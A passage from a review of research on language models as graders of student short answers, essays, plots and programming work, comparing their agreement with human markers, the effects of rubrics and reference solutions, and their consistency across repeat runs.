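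The plots came from student and AI-generated submissions to a laboratory course, and three people marked each plot from 0 to 5. Only three of the models could read images. Claude ranked the plots slightly better than Gemini did (a correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.88), but Gemini had the higher QWK, 0.93 compared with 0.80. On the total for a submission, out of 70, Gemini differed from the markers by 4.2 marks on average and Claude by 6.6, so a department that chose its grader by correlation alone would have picked the less accurate one. Pairs of markers differed by 2.4 to 5.2 marks.

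The essays are a useful comparison, although at about 300 words each they are not short answers in the usual sense. Five people marked each set out of 100 and hardly agreed on which essays were better. The models gave an average mark of 52 without guidance, while the human markers gave an average of 66. In British universities, that is the difference between a lower and an upper second-class mark. Giving the models the marking guide barely changed the gap.

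Yeadon and colleagues then added five sample sets with their marks to the prompt, and the models' average rose to 64. The average of all five models' marks was now only 3.2 marks away from the markers' average, while two markers typically differed by 6.8. The samples had shown the models which marks were common, but the models ranked the essays no better than before. Even a program that gave every set 66 marks without reading any of them would be only about 2.3 marks out, judging from the spread and reliability of the markers' own marks.

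### Explicit criteria and matters of judgement

Physics questions with a definite answer and plots with visible features were easier for the models to grade than essays. Jade and Yartsev found a similar but weaker pattern within their ventilation course. The ICC for consistency averaged 0.21 for checklist items, such as one that gave a mark for each of four ways of supplying oxygen. It averaged 0.07 for evaluative items, such as one that gave up to four marks for explaining how the evidence supports a treatment. Even 0.21 is poor, so a list of acceptable points was not enough to make this model agree with the expert.

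Four models from 2024 and early 2025 did better on answers from a university sustainability course. *Automatic Short-Answer Grading in Sustainability Education* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 with the markers' consensus on 232 answers. The rubric followed Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from recall to evaluation and creation. QWK for the total mark was between 0.585 and 0.640, while the markers' ICC with each other was between 0.667 and 0.800. Agreement fell as the criteria became more demanding and was notably low for the highest skills. The correlations, at 0.66 to 0.67, were only slightly higher than QWK, so the models must have disagreed with the markers mainly about which answers were better, rather than about how severely to mark.

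Rewriting the rubric can improve agreement with human markers. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments* (2026), Olvet, Kruidering and colleagues had GPT-4o mark 523 answers to four examination questions at two American medical schools. For each question, one member of staff had marked all the answers. After each round of marking, staff studied the disagreements and made the rubric more specific. Two questions had a list of points worth a mark each, and the other two called for an overall judgement on a six-point scale. The figures are QWK.

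| Question | Type of rubric | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited syndrome | List of points | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Two kinds of bacteria | List of points | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Drug dose | Overall judgement | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Drug poisoning | Overall judgement | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

An overall rubric worked well for the dose question, probably because two of the question's three parts were calculations with one right answer. The poisoning question asked students to connect a drug's action on nerve receptors to a patient's symptoms. In the third round, staff added a model answer to its rubric, and agreement fell. A model answer had also caused problems on the bacteria question, where GPT-4o deducted a mark if students left out a detail that was in the model answer but carried no marks.

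Olvet and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can mark reliably after this process. But they used the same answers in every round, so the rubric could have become fitted to those students' mistakes. Staff also changed their marks when they decided GPT-4o had been right, which raised agreement without any change in the model. Some of those corrections were surely justified, since staff had given credit for true statements that didn't answer the question. The fair test would be to keep the rubric unchanged and use it on next year's answers.

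Expert rubrics don't always improve a model's agreement with human markers, even in factual subjects. Bolgova, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models as graders of medical short answer questions*, collected 804 answers in anatomy, histology, embryology and physiology, and had three staff members mark every answer. GPT-4.1, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek marked the answers once using their own criteria and once using the experts' rubric. The rubric significantly improved agreement for some combinations of model and question and reduced it for others.

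The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.69, and the highest kappa between a model and the experts on any question was 0.61, for Claude. On the question where the experts agreed least, their kappa was 0.57 and DeepSeek's kappa with them was 0.53. The gap was small largely because the experts' own agreement was low. The models also differed from the experts in how strictly they marked unsatisfactory answers.

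The physics study suggests why giving models a solution can both help and harm their grading. Yeadon and colleagues looked at school and textbook questions on which all five models completely contradicted the markers. Without a solution, the models all gave full marks to 13 answers that the markers had given zero, typically because a wrong number came with sensible units and notation. With the solution in the prompt, this happened only twice, but the number of fully correct answers that all five models gave zero rose from 9 to 12. In one of these questions, the solution was 9.4 yards and the models rejected the more exact 9.361. A solution helps models catch wrong numbers, but it doesn't specify how much rounding or rewording is acceptable unless the teacher adds that.

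An error in the reference solution is worse. When Yeadon and colleagues deliberately changed the solutions, for example by reversing a sign, the average error of the five models combined rose from 8% of the available marks to 32%. The models still ranked the answers roughly correctly, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.74, but penalised many correct answers for not matching the false solution.

### Weak and strong answers

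A grader's average severity can hide leniency towards poor answers and harshness towards good ones. Grévisse (2024), in *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education*, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long superseded, on 2,288 examination answers from 12 medical courses in Luxembourg. One person had marked each answer. GPT-4 was slightly severe overall, giving 65% of the available marks on average, compared with 68% from the markers. But it gave a median of a third of the marks to answers that the markers considered entirely wrong.

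GPT-4 also often deducted marks from answers that the markers considered fully correct. When it gave full marks, the marker had done the same 91% of the time, compared with 72% for Gemini. A teacher who wanted to skip checking some answers could therefore have trusted GPT-4's full marks more than Gemini's, even though Gemini's average mark was not significantly different from the markers'.

Hassanein and colleagues found the same generosity to poor work in the dental study. After adjusting for question level and writing style, they estimated that DeepSeek-3 was about 1.5 marks out of 12 more generous to incorrect answers than to borderline ones.

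Part of this pattern is a statistical effect unrelated to language models. If the first marker gives zero, a second mark can only be equal or higher, and if the first gives full marks, it can only be equal or lower. More generally, answers with very low marks include some that were judged too harshly, and any second marker will tend to give those more, even without being lenient. Having another person mark the same answers helps separate this effect from real generosity by the models. In the Hebrew biology study described earlier, a second expert gave no credit to the answers that the first considered worthless, while all the prompted models gave some. Those experts were unusually consistent, but the comparison suggests that some of the models' generosity is real.

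### Studies in which models match markers

The best agreement in a recent course study comes from examinations on liver and digestive diseases at Sorbonne University in Paris. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026) had six models and three doctors mark 902 answers to 12 questions, giving each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The prompt included examples of correct answers and any guidelines the human markers had used.

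| Comparison | QWK |
|---|---|
| One marker with another | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the majority of markers | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| GPT-4o3 with the majority | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| GPT-5 with the majority | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Mistral Pro with the majority | 0.56 to 0.63 |
| GPT-4.5 with the majority | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o with the majority | 0.29 to 0.31 |

The paper's "GPT-4o3" is presumably OpenAI's o3. The models' ranges cover two runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 varied least between them.

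Sidali and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o3 as near human level. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the majority mark from three markers is a less noisy reference than one marker's mark. Comparing each model with one marker at a time would be fairer. The study covers one specialty at one university, and its three markers were among its authors. The models also received many answers to the same question in one prompt, so the mark for one answer could depend on the others. Even so, a QWK near 0.90 on real examination answers is strong evidence that a prompted model can apply a simple three-step scale to factual medical answers.

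The results depended heavily on the model. A department that tried GPT-4o would have rejected automated grading, while one that tried Claude Sonnet 4 might have adopted it. GPT-5 did worse than both of the leading models, although it came out after them. GPT-4o did better in the American medical schools, where it reached 0.65 to 0.78 on three of the four questions before staff had improved the rubrics. Putting many answers in one prompt may have affected GPT-4o more than the other models. All six models have newer successors, so the exact figures are out of date, but the differences between models are a good reason for a course to test the one it plans to use.

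Four of the five questions on which the Paris markers agreed least were also among the worst for both leading models. The pooled analysis of school pupils' answers found no such link, but neither study has enough questions to settle whether there is one. Sidali and colleagues suggest that some of the questions or guidelines were too vague, in which case rewriting them would help human markers as well as programs.

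*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) rates several models as better than a human marker on two computer science examinations. Two people marked all 114 papers in the first examination (about 35 marks) and all 208 in the second (about 65 marks). The reported figures imply that the two markers' totals differed by an average of 2.8 marks in the first and 5.2 in the second. The models' totals typically differed from each marker's by 2.3 to 2.6 marks in the first and a little over 4 in the second. "Better" therefore means that a model was closer to the two markers than they were to each other.

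This comparison is more demanding than one with an average or a majority. If two markers make independent errors of equal size, a perfect grader would differ from each of them by about 2.0 marks in the first examination, and a third marker of the same quality would differ by 2.8. The models' differences fall between these two figures, so on that assumption their totals were more accurate than a single marker's. The advantage is small in the first examination, where one model's lead was 0.48 marks (95% interval 0.05 to 0.90), and some models only equalled the markers.

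The comparison uses totals for a whole paper, so an extra mark on one question offsets a missing mark on another. It is good evidence for using a model as a second marker to catch papers with a badly wrong total, but weaker evidence for giving students the model's mark on each answer.

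## Programming exercises from real courses

The cricket exercise described earlier came from a Java examination that Pathak and colleagues studied. The student's program did not compile, so it would have scored 0 on unit tests alone, but markers using a rubric gave it 8 out of 9.

Both marks are correct, because tests measure whether a program works as submitted, while this rubric measures how much of the intended method the student wrote. Instructors have to decide which they want to measure before anyone can judge whether an automated grader gave the right mark.

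Rubric marking can also miss faults, as the same program shows. The method receives the name of the file to read but ignores it and always opens `InputCricketData.csv`. The markers still gave the mark for opening the specified file. If the code were fixed so that it compiled, it could pass a test that used `InputCricketData.csv` but would fail a test that used any other file. The markers may have overlooked this or decided to forgive it. Most studies of code grading treat such marks as correct, so a model that deducted a mark here would count as too severe.

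### Eighteen models marking the same answers

In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 language models mark 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course in Poznań. Cognitive science students had written the answers over four years, in tests on topics from conditional statements to graphical interfaces. Teachers had given each answer 1 for correct, 0.5 for almost correct or 0 for incorrect, and the models used the same scale. All the models date from August 2025 or earlier, so they are at least a year behind current ones.

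| Model | Mean mark | ICC with teachers | ICC with teachers, ignoring severity | ICC with majority of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.61 | 0.470 | 0.49 | 0.664 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.52 | 0.365 | 0.42 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.438 | 0.49 | 0.822 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.51 | 0.428 | 0.49 | 0.808 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.49 | 0.433 | 0.50 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.421 | 0.49 | 0.864 |
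| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 0.430 | 0.51 | 0.836 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.45 | 0.395 | 0.50 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.43 | 0.392 | 0.49 | 0.892 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 | 0.394 | 0.50 | 0.874 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.42 | 0.382 | 0.49 | 0.888 |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | 0.378 | 0.49 | 0.871 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.366 | 0.48 | 0.860 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40 | 0.361 | 0.48 | 0.877 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 0.314 | 0.42 | 0.782 |
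| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | 0.311 | 0.43 | 0.803 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.35 | 0.295 | 0.42 | 0.791 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.29 | 0.204 | 0.32 | 0.599 |

The figures that ignore severity follow from the means and standard deviations that Jukiewicz published. The others are Jukiewicz's own.

The teachers' average mark was 73%, higher than any model's. They gave full marks to 63% of the answers and, judging from their average, no marks to about 18%, whereas GPT-5 gave no marks to 48%. The models also differed widely from one another, with average marks for the same work ranging from 29% to 61%.

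Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed best with the teachers, ahead of much more capable models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But it was also the most lenient model, and this version of the ICC measures absolute agreement, which falls when one marker is more severe than the other. When severity is ignored, the ICC is 0.49 for all three models and between 0.48 and 0.51 for 13 of the 18. Haiku's lead therefore came from its leniency. Adding a constant to each model's marks would bring most of them level, but only at about 0.5, which is still poor agreement.

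The models agreed much better with each other. When Jukiewicz used the most common mark among the 18 models as the reference, the ICC rose to between 0.60 and 0.89. This comparison is partly circular, because each model's own mark counts towards the reference and eight of the 18 come from OpenAI. Models from one company tend to mark alike. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had a kappa of 0.74, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku's kappa with other models rarely exceeded 0.30.

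Jukiewicz considers two explanations for the gap between models and teachers: tired or lenient teachers may have passed faulty programs, or the models may share the same errors. The prompt may be another cause. Each model had to solve the exercise, compare its solution with the student's, and choose between "correct", "almost correct" and "incorrect". The prompt included neither a reference solution nor the definitions of the three grades. A program that works in some cases and fails in others is almost correct by those definitions, but a model given only the labels could reasonably call it incorrect. The full rubric made a large difference to GPT-5-mini on ALICE, so the missing definitions may well explain a good part of the gap. Running the programs would also have settled some of the disagreements about which answers were fully correct.

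A model can also mark too harshly in one examination and too generously in another. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* reports average marks from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on two programming examinations. In computer vision, the model gave 19.8 out of 35, compared with 25.3 from the human markers. In machine learning, it gave 40.5 out of about 65, compared with their 30.9. Adding marks to correct the computer vision results would have made the machine learning results even more generous. Across 17 open-weight models, accuracy in one examination was also unrelated to accuracy in the other (a correlation of −0.07).

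Fine-tuning removed most of this problem. The researchers used LoRA to train five small models on about 3,900 marked answers from both examinations combined, then tested them on other students' papers. Before fine-tuning, the models' average bias ranged from 5.9 marks too low to 9.5 too high. Afterwards, every model was too lenient by less than one mark on average in both examinations. In nine of ten comparisons, the fine-tuned model was significantly closer to the two markers than they were to each other. These results are for unseen answers from students in the same two courses. Models trained on only one examination also improved on the other, but by much less.

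### A rubric for each question

Written criteria should narrow such differences, and Pathak and colleagues tested how specific the criteria need to be. They used 230 programs, 80 from the Java examination and 150 from a practice website with exercises on data structures and algorithms. Two final-year students agreed on a mark for each program.

A general rubric can apply to any exercise. One that the researchers tested gives 60 of its 100 marks for correctness and the rest for format, speed and memory use. A question-specific rubric lists the steps of a solution. For an exercise on checking whether two words are anagrams, the rubric covers three solutions, with separate marks for each. One is to sort the letters of both words and compare the results.

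Pathak and colleagues also introduced a measure of severity that they call leniency:

$$\text{leniency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_i - m_i}{M}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grader's mark for program *i*, $m_i$ is the markers' mark, *M* is the maximum mark, and *N* is the number of programs. This is the signed bias as a share of the available marks, so a negative value means the grader is too severe.

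| Method | Java exam: correlation | Java exam: leniency | Practice site: correlation | Practice site: leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a model solution | 0.35 | – | 0.13 | – |
| Language model, no rubric | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.42 | −0.32 |
| General rubric, majority vote | 0.90 | −0.07 | 0.56 | −0.10 |
| Specific rubric, majority vote | 0.90 | −0.07 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Specific rubric, all at once | 0.91 | +0.08 | – | – |
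| Specific rubric, one item at a time | 0.74 | −0.33 | – | – |

Pathak and colleagues conclude that question-specific rubrics substantially outperform general ones, which was true for the practice exercises but not for the examination, where the two did equally well. The examination students filled in a template, so their programs resembled the model solution, which the majority-vote prompts also included. The practice exercises allowed very different solutions, and a list of accepted approaches helped much more there. Part of the difference also arises because the human markers used the specific rubric themselves, so a grader using a general rubric that awards marks for speed and memory use will disagree with markers who awarded them for something else.

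The correlations for the examination are probably higher than a normal class would produce, because Pathak and colleagues chose 20 scripts from each of four bands of marks, which gives a wider spread than most classes have. The practice programs are even less like those from a real course. For each of 25 exercises, the researchers chose three correct programs, one incorrect program, one that ran too slowly and one that did not compile.

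Applying the rubric one item at a time made GPT-4o mini far too severe. Its leniency of −0.33 means that students lost an average of 11.5 marks out of 35, even though the prompt instructed it to mark liberally. Pathak and colleagues explain that a model with a single item to check tends to give no mark unless the code meets that item completely. The model may also deduct marks twice for the same mistake, because a prompt containing only the item "add the new player to the list" doesn't show that the student has already lost a mark for creating the list wrongly.

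The choice of model also mattered. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked the whole rubric at once, its leniency was almost exactly zero, so its average mark was more accurate than GPT-4o mini's. But it ranked the students less accurately, with a correlation of 0.84 rather than 0.91.

### Linux commands and notebooks

Some of the closest agreement comes from grading answers that are only a command or two long. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* tested four models from late 2025 and early 2026 on 1,200 answers from second-year students in Spain, first without the instructors' rubric and then with it. It compared the models' marks with the consensus of the three instructors whose close agreement was described earlier.

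| | ICC without rubric | ICC with rubric | Average error with rubric (marks) | Students failed, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.100 | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.863 | 0.124 | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.779 | 0.847 | 0.132 | 37.9% |
| GLM-5 | 0.793 | 0.844 | 0.126 | 48.3% |
| Instructors | – | 0.949 | 0.028 | 42.5% |

The models' ICCs ignore differences in severity but the instructors' ICC does not, so the errors are easier to compare. Gemini's marks were off by an average of 0.10 on questions worth 0.25 to 1.25 marks, more than three times the difference between instructors. Even with identical rubrics, the failure rate would have been 38% or 48%, depending on whether GPT-5.2 or GLM-5 did the grading.

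The rubric improved every model's agreement. Its lists of accepted solutions and deductions gave the models many decisions that they would otherwise have had to guess. According to the paper's text, only the second prompt included a correct answer, but the printed template for the first also has a place for one. If both prompts included a correct answer, the improvement came from the rest of the rubric.

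The paper recommends having a model grade simple questions and people grade more complex ones, on the grounds that agreement falls steadily as questions become more demanding. Its figures give little support for a steady decline. Gemini's ICC was 0.894 on the simplest of four levels and 0.883 on the most advanced. Claude and GLM had their lowest agreement on the second-simplest level, where students copy, move and delete files.

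Notebooks are harder to mark because an answer may depend on an earlier choice. Hajizada and colleagues used their system in a machine-learning course with 24 students in Qatar. Two instructors independently marked five students' work on one assignment, which gave 130 question scores. The two instructors' kappa with each other was 0.77, and the system's kappa with them was 0.87 and 0.84. This is encouraging, but five students is a very small sample, and the instructors had also designed the system. Hajizada and colleagues do not claim that it marks better than people.

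They also ran the system on 171 laboratory tests that staff had marked in earlier terms. The correlation between the system's total marks and the staff's ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across tests, and the average difference ranged from 4% to 20% of the available marks. The test with the largest difference had a correlation of 0.93, so the system ranked those students in nearly the same order as staff did, but its marks differed from theirs by an average of 26 out of 130.

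Agreement can also be high for work with planted or known faults. In *A Preliminary Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Grading Debugging Problems*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models to grade debugging exercises from two Python courses. Every model's marks correlated with the human rubric marks at more than 0.90. Marks for partly correct solutions still varied, and Pang and colleagues recommend using the models for preliminary scoring with a person in charge.

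### Why the results differ so much

Qiu and colleagues found no agreement between their system and the tutors in a first-year engineering course in Canberra. Across 79 notebooks, the two sets of marks had a correlation of −0.177. The 95% interval for a sample of this size is roughly −0.38 to +0.05, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a useful positive relationship. The system also marked more harshly, averaging 60 out of 100 against the tutors' 81, although the tutors' average covers 184 submissions.

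Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to different "evaluation philosophies". They also argue that the system and the tutors recognised similar differences in quality, because both gave many high marks and had a tail of low ones. But the similarity in distribution doesn't show this, because randomly shuffling the system's marks among the students would leave the distribution unchanged.

A technical fault is at least as likely an explanation. The system could not process 41 of the 120 submissions, so it flagged them for manual review and gave them a provisional zero. The paper also prints seven pairs of comments from tutors and the system. In one pair, the tutor praises the documentation and the re-use of code, while the system reports that the code and text are missing, which suggests that the model may not have received the student's work. The system also divided one assignment's rubric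 into 24 parts and marked each separately, a method similar to the one that made GPT-4o mini too severe in the Java examination.

Agreement rates are also hard to interpret without knowing the spread of marks. In *Large Language Model Performance in Automatic Assessment on an Introductory Programming Course*, Rytilahti, Kaila and Ingman had GPT-4o mark 1,049 weekly submissions to a Python course in Turku, using the teachers' rubric and a 0 to 20 scale. Its mark matched the teachers' on 35% to 52% of submissions, depending on the week. The teachers had given full marks to 63% of all submissions, and a program that gave everyone 20 would have matched them more often than GPT-4o did in each of the four weeks.

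| Work | Marking guide the model received | Agreement with markers |
|---|---|---|
| 79 engineering notebooks | Rubric, in separate parts | Correlation −0.18 |
| 6,081 Python answers | Names of three grades | ICC 0.20 to 0.47 |
| 1,049 weekly Python submissions | Teachers' rubric | Same mark for 43% |
| 80 Java examination scripts | Specific rubric | Correlation 0.74 to 0.91 |
| 171 machine-learning notebooks | Rubric based on a reference solution | Correlation 0.73 to 0.98 |
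| 1,200 answers with Linux commands | Rubric with accepted solutions and deductions | ICC 0.84 to 0.89 |

The studies used different measures on different work, so the table can't rank models or methods, but it suggests that the marking guide matters a great deal. The models with the most explicit guides did well, and those in Poznań, which had almost no guide, did badly. GPT-4o's results in Turku show that a rubric isn't always enough. Some of the exercises there were open-ended, including one in which students planned a program without writing it. The rubric also used an abbreviation for the maximum mark, which led the model to grade some submissions on the wrong scale, and the researchers had to exclude them.

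The good results also benefited from widely spread marks. Most of the Linux answers deserved either full marks or none, and Pathak and colleagues chose scripts to cover the whole range. The quality of the human marking probably affected the results too. The Linux instructors agreed closely with one another, whereas the people who graded Java assignments for Messer and colleagues agreed so little, even about correctness, that no grader could have matched them all.

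### Errors in marking code

Someone has to examine the faults that a grader reports, because a correlation doesn't explain why a student lost a mark. *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) separates faults that make a program fail its unit tests from complaints that are irrelevant to the tests, such as a preference for a `for` loop over a `while` loop. It also looks for reported faults that do not exist, such as when a model states that a program gives the wrong output for an input it handles correctly.

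The Turku course provides a rough upper limit on how often such unjustified deductions happen. Teachers gave 20 out of 20 to 658 submissions, and GPT-4o deducted marks from about half of them. The rate ranged from 35% in the first week, when students completed simple programs, to 59% in the third, when they planned a program and extended an existing one. Some of these deductions must have been fair, since busy teachers overlook small faults, but Rytilahti and colleagues did not check how many.

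They then gave the first review back to GPT-4o, with instructions to comment on it as a member of a review board and change the mark if necessary. This reduced the share of submissions with full marks from the teachers that lost marks from GPT-4o, from about half to a third. A further review by a "chairperson" made hardly any difference. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because most of the teachers' marks were at or near the maximum, so anything that raises marks will increase agreement, whether or not the model has corrected a real error. In a sample of 100 first-week submissions, the teachers gave full marks to 64. The reasoning model o1-preview gave full marks to 49 of those 64, compared with 40 for GPT-4o's first review.

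Small models can be much worse. *Open, Small, Rigmarole* (2025) examined the feedback that Llama 3.2 3B, a model that can run on an ordinary computer, gave on two programming exercises. The model suggested corrections every time, but none of its feedback was completely correct. Only 9% of its attempts to locate a fault were fully right. It hardly ever noticed errors such as `if (size = 0)`, which a Java compiler catches instantly. Here the student has written `=`, which assigns a value, instead of `==`, which compares two values.

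A grader that misses fewer faults can also report more false ones. Jukiewicz cites one study in which GPT-3.5 was usually right about the faults it reported but missed many others, and another in which GPT-4 found almost every fault but also reported more that were not there. A grader that reports fewer faults will give higher marks, so its severity depends partly on which error it makes more often.

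A model can also make mistakes when it works out the correct solution itself. *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* tested two older models' corrections of students' programs for two exercises. Between 94% and 97% of GPT-4 Turbo's corrections passed the unit tests, but only 73% to 75% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Newer models write much better code and should have little trouble with beginners' exercises, but mistakes are still a risk with small models and unusual assignments.

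A model given a reference solution may also penalise valid alternatives. In the computer vision examination, leaving out the reference solution reduced the average error of one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, by about 3 marks out of 35. For Gemini Flash-Lite, the same change increased the error by about 0.8 marks and made its marking lenient instead of slightly severe. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* did not measure how often its models penalised correct but unconventional code. Hajizada and colleagues try to prevent this by loosening the rubric and leaving out the reference solution, but they do not report what happens without those steps.

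In the Linux examination, models penalised students for file names that differed from those in the model answer, even when the students had correctly created those files in an earlier question. One harmless difference could lose a student marks in several places. The paper describes this as a recurring failure but does not report the number of cases. Including the whole examination in the prompt might reduce it. The notebook system similarly marks linked questions together to avoid deducting twice for one mistake.

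Some of the prompts in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* told models to be harsh and never to give partial credit for a task that did not run correctly. The researchers read the explanations from two models that gave many zeros under these instructions. For 20% of one model's zeros and 43% of the other's, the explanation listed partial credit that the student had earned, but the recorded score was still 0. The researchers did not run any code, so it is unknown how many of the models' "does not run" verdicts were correct.

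### What unit tests miss

Test results don't contain invented faults, because the program either produces the expected output or it doesn't. But a test suite can itself be wrong or incomplete, and *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) points out that its accuracy is hard to assess. The paper describes a tool that generates tests from a teacher's reference solution and checks how accurate they are. This saves teachers work, although these tests would presumably reproduce any mistake in the solution. The paper adds that students can become confused and frustrated when a platform hides the tests.

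In the cricket exercise, a test suite that used only `InputCricketData.csv` would never detect that the program ignores the file name it receives. Output tests also don't assess the quality of an explanation or a chart, so notebook courses have usually left these to human markers.

Tests also stop distinguishing between students when nearly everyone passes. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) found this in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where students were allowed to use AI to write their programs and test scores were close to the maximum. The researchers therefore had a language model ask each student three questions about specific lines of their own code. A second model marked the students' typed answers, and a third marked the quality of the code without access to the conversation.

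The marks for code quality and for the students' answers were unrelated (a correlation of −0.07 over 216 submissions). The marks for answers did correlate with students' average degree grades, at 0.42. Sarne and colleagues have not compared any of these marks with human examiners' marks, so they can't show that the model examined students accurately. But the result fits a problem that predates AI assistants. In a 2021 study they cite, about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their own code.

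Students' use of AI assistants limits rubric marking as much as testing. If an AI assistant wrote most of a program, a human marker and a language model could agree perfectly on its quality, but their marks would give little information about the student. This problem can't be seen in any of the agreement figures for code, because they compare two marks for the same program.

### Letting a grader run the code

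A language model that can run a student's program, or that receives test results, should make fewer errors about what the program does. The best evidence comes from professional code and is mixed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments. In one from 2026, five of six models rejected fewer acceptable code changes when they received official test results, and two of them then judged every change correctly. In another from the same year, telling two models that a program had passed all its tests had no significant effect on their judgements. Tests that a model writes for itself can reject correct programs.

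None of the course studies compares a model's marks for student programs when it can run them with its marks when it cannot. Qiu and colleagues combined unit tests with a language model and still found no correlation with tutors' marks, but their system may have failed for other reasons. Pathak and colleagues gave the model the compiler's messages and told it to ignore syntax errors. The notebook system reads students' saved output without rerunning the code, so it could mistake output from an earlier version of a program for the current result. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) used a tool that can run commands on a computer, but to mark handwritten examination papers rather than programs.

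Reliable test results could stop a model from claiming that a working program gives the wrong output, and could reveal bugs the model had missed. They would help much less with its other errors. For example, testing the cricket program confirms that it does not compile, but the markers already knew that when they gave it 8 out of 9. A model given the same result could still award 0, especially if the prompt told it to withhold credit from code that does not run.

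## Repeat runs, prompts and rubrics: whether the same answer gets the same mark

A prompted language model may give the same answer one mark today and two tomorrow with the same prompt, whereas a unit test normally gives the same program the same result every time. Rewording the rubric or switching to a new version of the model can also shift the marks of a whole class.

### Where the variation comes from

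A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/T}}$$

This is the softmax function again, with every score divided by *T*. Suppose a model marking the washing answer gives the tokens "0", "1" and "2" scores of 0, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "1" in 67% of runs and "2" in 24%, so two runs give the same mark only about half the time. At 0.5, it writes "1" in 87% of runs. At zero, the program takes the most likely token. If the model writes an explanation first, a change in the explanation can also change the mark.

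Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical marks from a model on a company's servers. Yeadon and colleagues attribute this to servers processing requests in batches and to some models routing each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Both can change the calculation slightly, which can change the mark when the decision is close. Some newer models don't allow a temperature of zero. The GPT-5 models that Hajizada and colleagues used have a minimum of 1.

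A fine-tuned encoder picks the most probable mark without random sampling, so the same text gets the same mark unless the weights or software change. A language model can be just as consistent. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) tested a fine-tuned Llama model and GPT-4, both at a temperature of zero, and only Llama was perfectly consistent. But a consistent mark isn't necessarily a good one. An encoder that gives one level a probability of 0.51 and the next 0.49 will always assign the first, even though the two are almost equally probable.

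### How much marks change between runs

Hajizada and colleagues graded 23 students' notebooks five times with each of four models. With GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of zero, 65% of students got the same score in all five runs, and nobody's score varied by more than 1 point. With GPT-5, only 13% got the same score every time, and one student's score varied by 5 points. The confidence labels that determine which answers staff check first also changed in about 8% of cases. They link the difference between the two models to temperature, which is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

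Figures for a whole class can stay almost the same between runs while individual students' marks change. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 students' exam papers, each out of 40 marks, four times. The class average stayed between 15.09 and 15.18, and the correlation with human markers stayed between 0.962 and 0.966, but only 49% of students got the same total in all four runs. Between any two runs, 23% of totals differed by more than one mark.

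Human markers are inconsistent too. Sidali and colleagues report that when the Paris doctors marked medical answers a second time, their QWK with their own earlier marks was between 0.85 and 0.98. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.93 and GPT-5 0.85, so by that standard some prompted graders are already consistent enough.

### Consistent and wrong

Zhao and Li had three models score 996 science answers three times each. The results show how far stability and correctness can differ. Each score was the average of five marks from 0 to 4, for aspects such as whether the answer covered the required concepts and related them correctly. The last two rows compare each model's three-run average with the collection's labels, again counting an average of 3 or more as "correct".

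| | GPT | DeepSeek | Qianwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC for a single run | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Identical scores in two runs | 36% | 72% | 41% |
| Average difference between runs (out of 4) | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Kappa with official labels | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Answers misclassified | 154 | 159 | 169 |

DeepSeek repeated its scores twice as often as GPT did, but misclassified slightly more answers. The error counts are worse than they look, because only 250 of the answers are labelled "correct" and a program that rejected every answer would misclassify only those.

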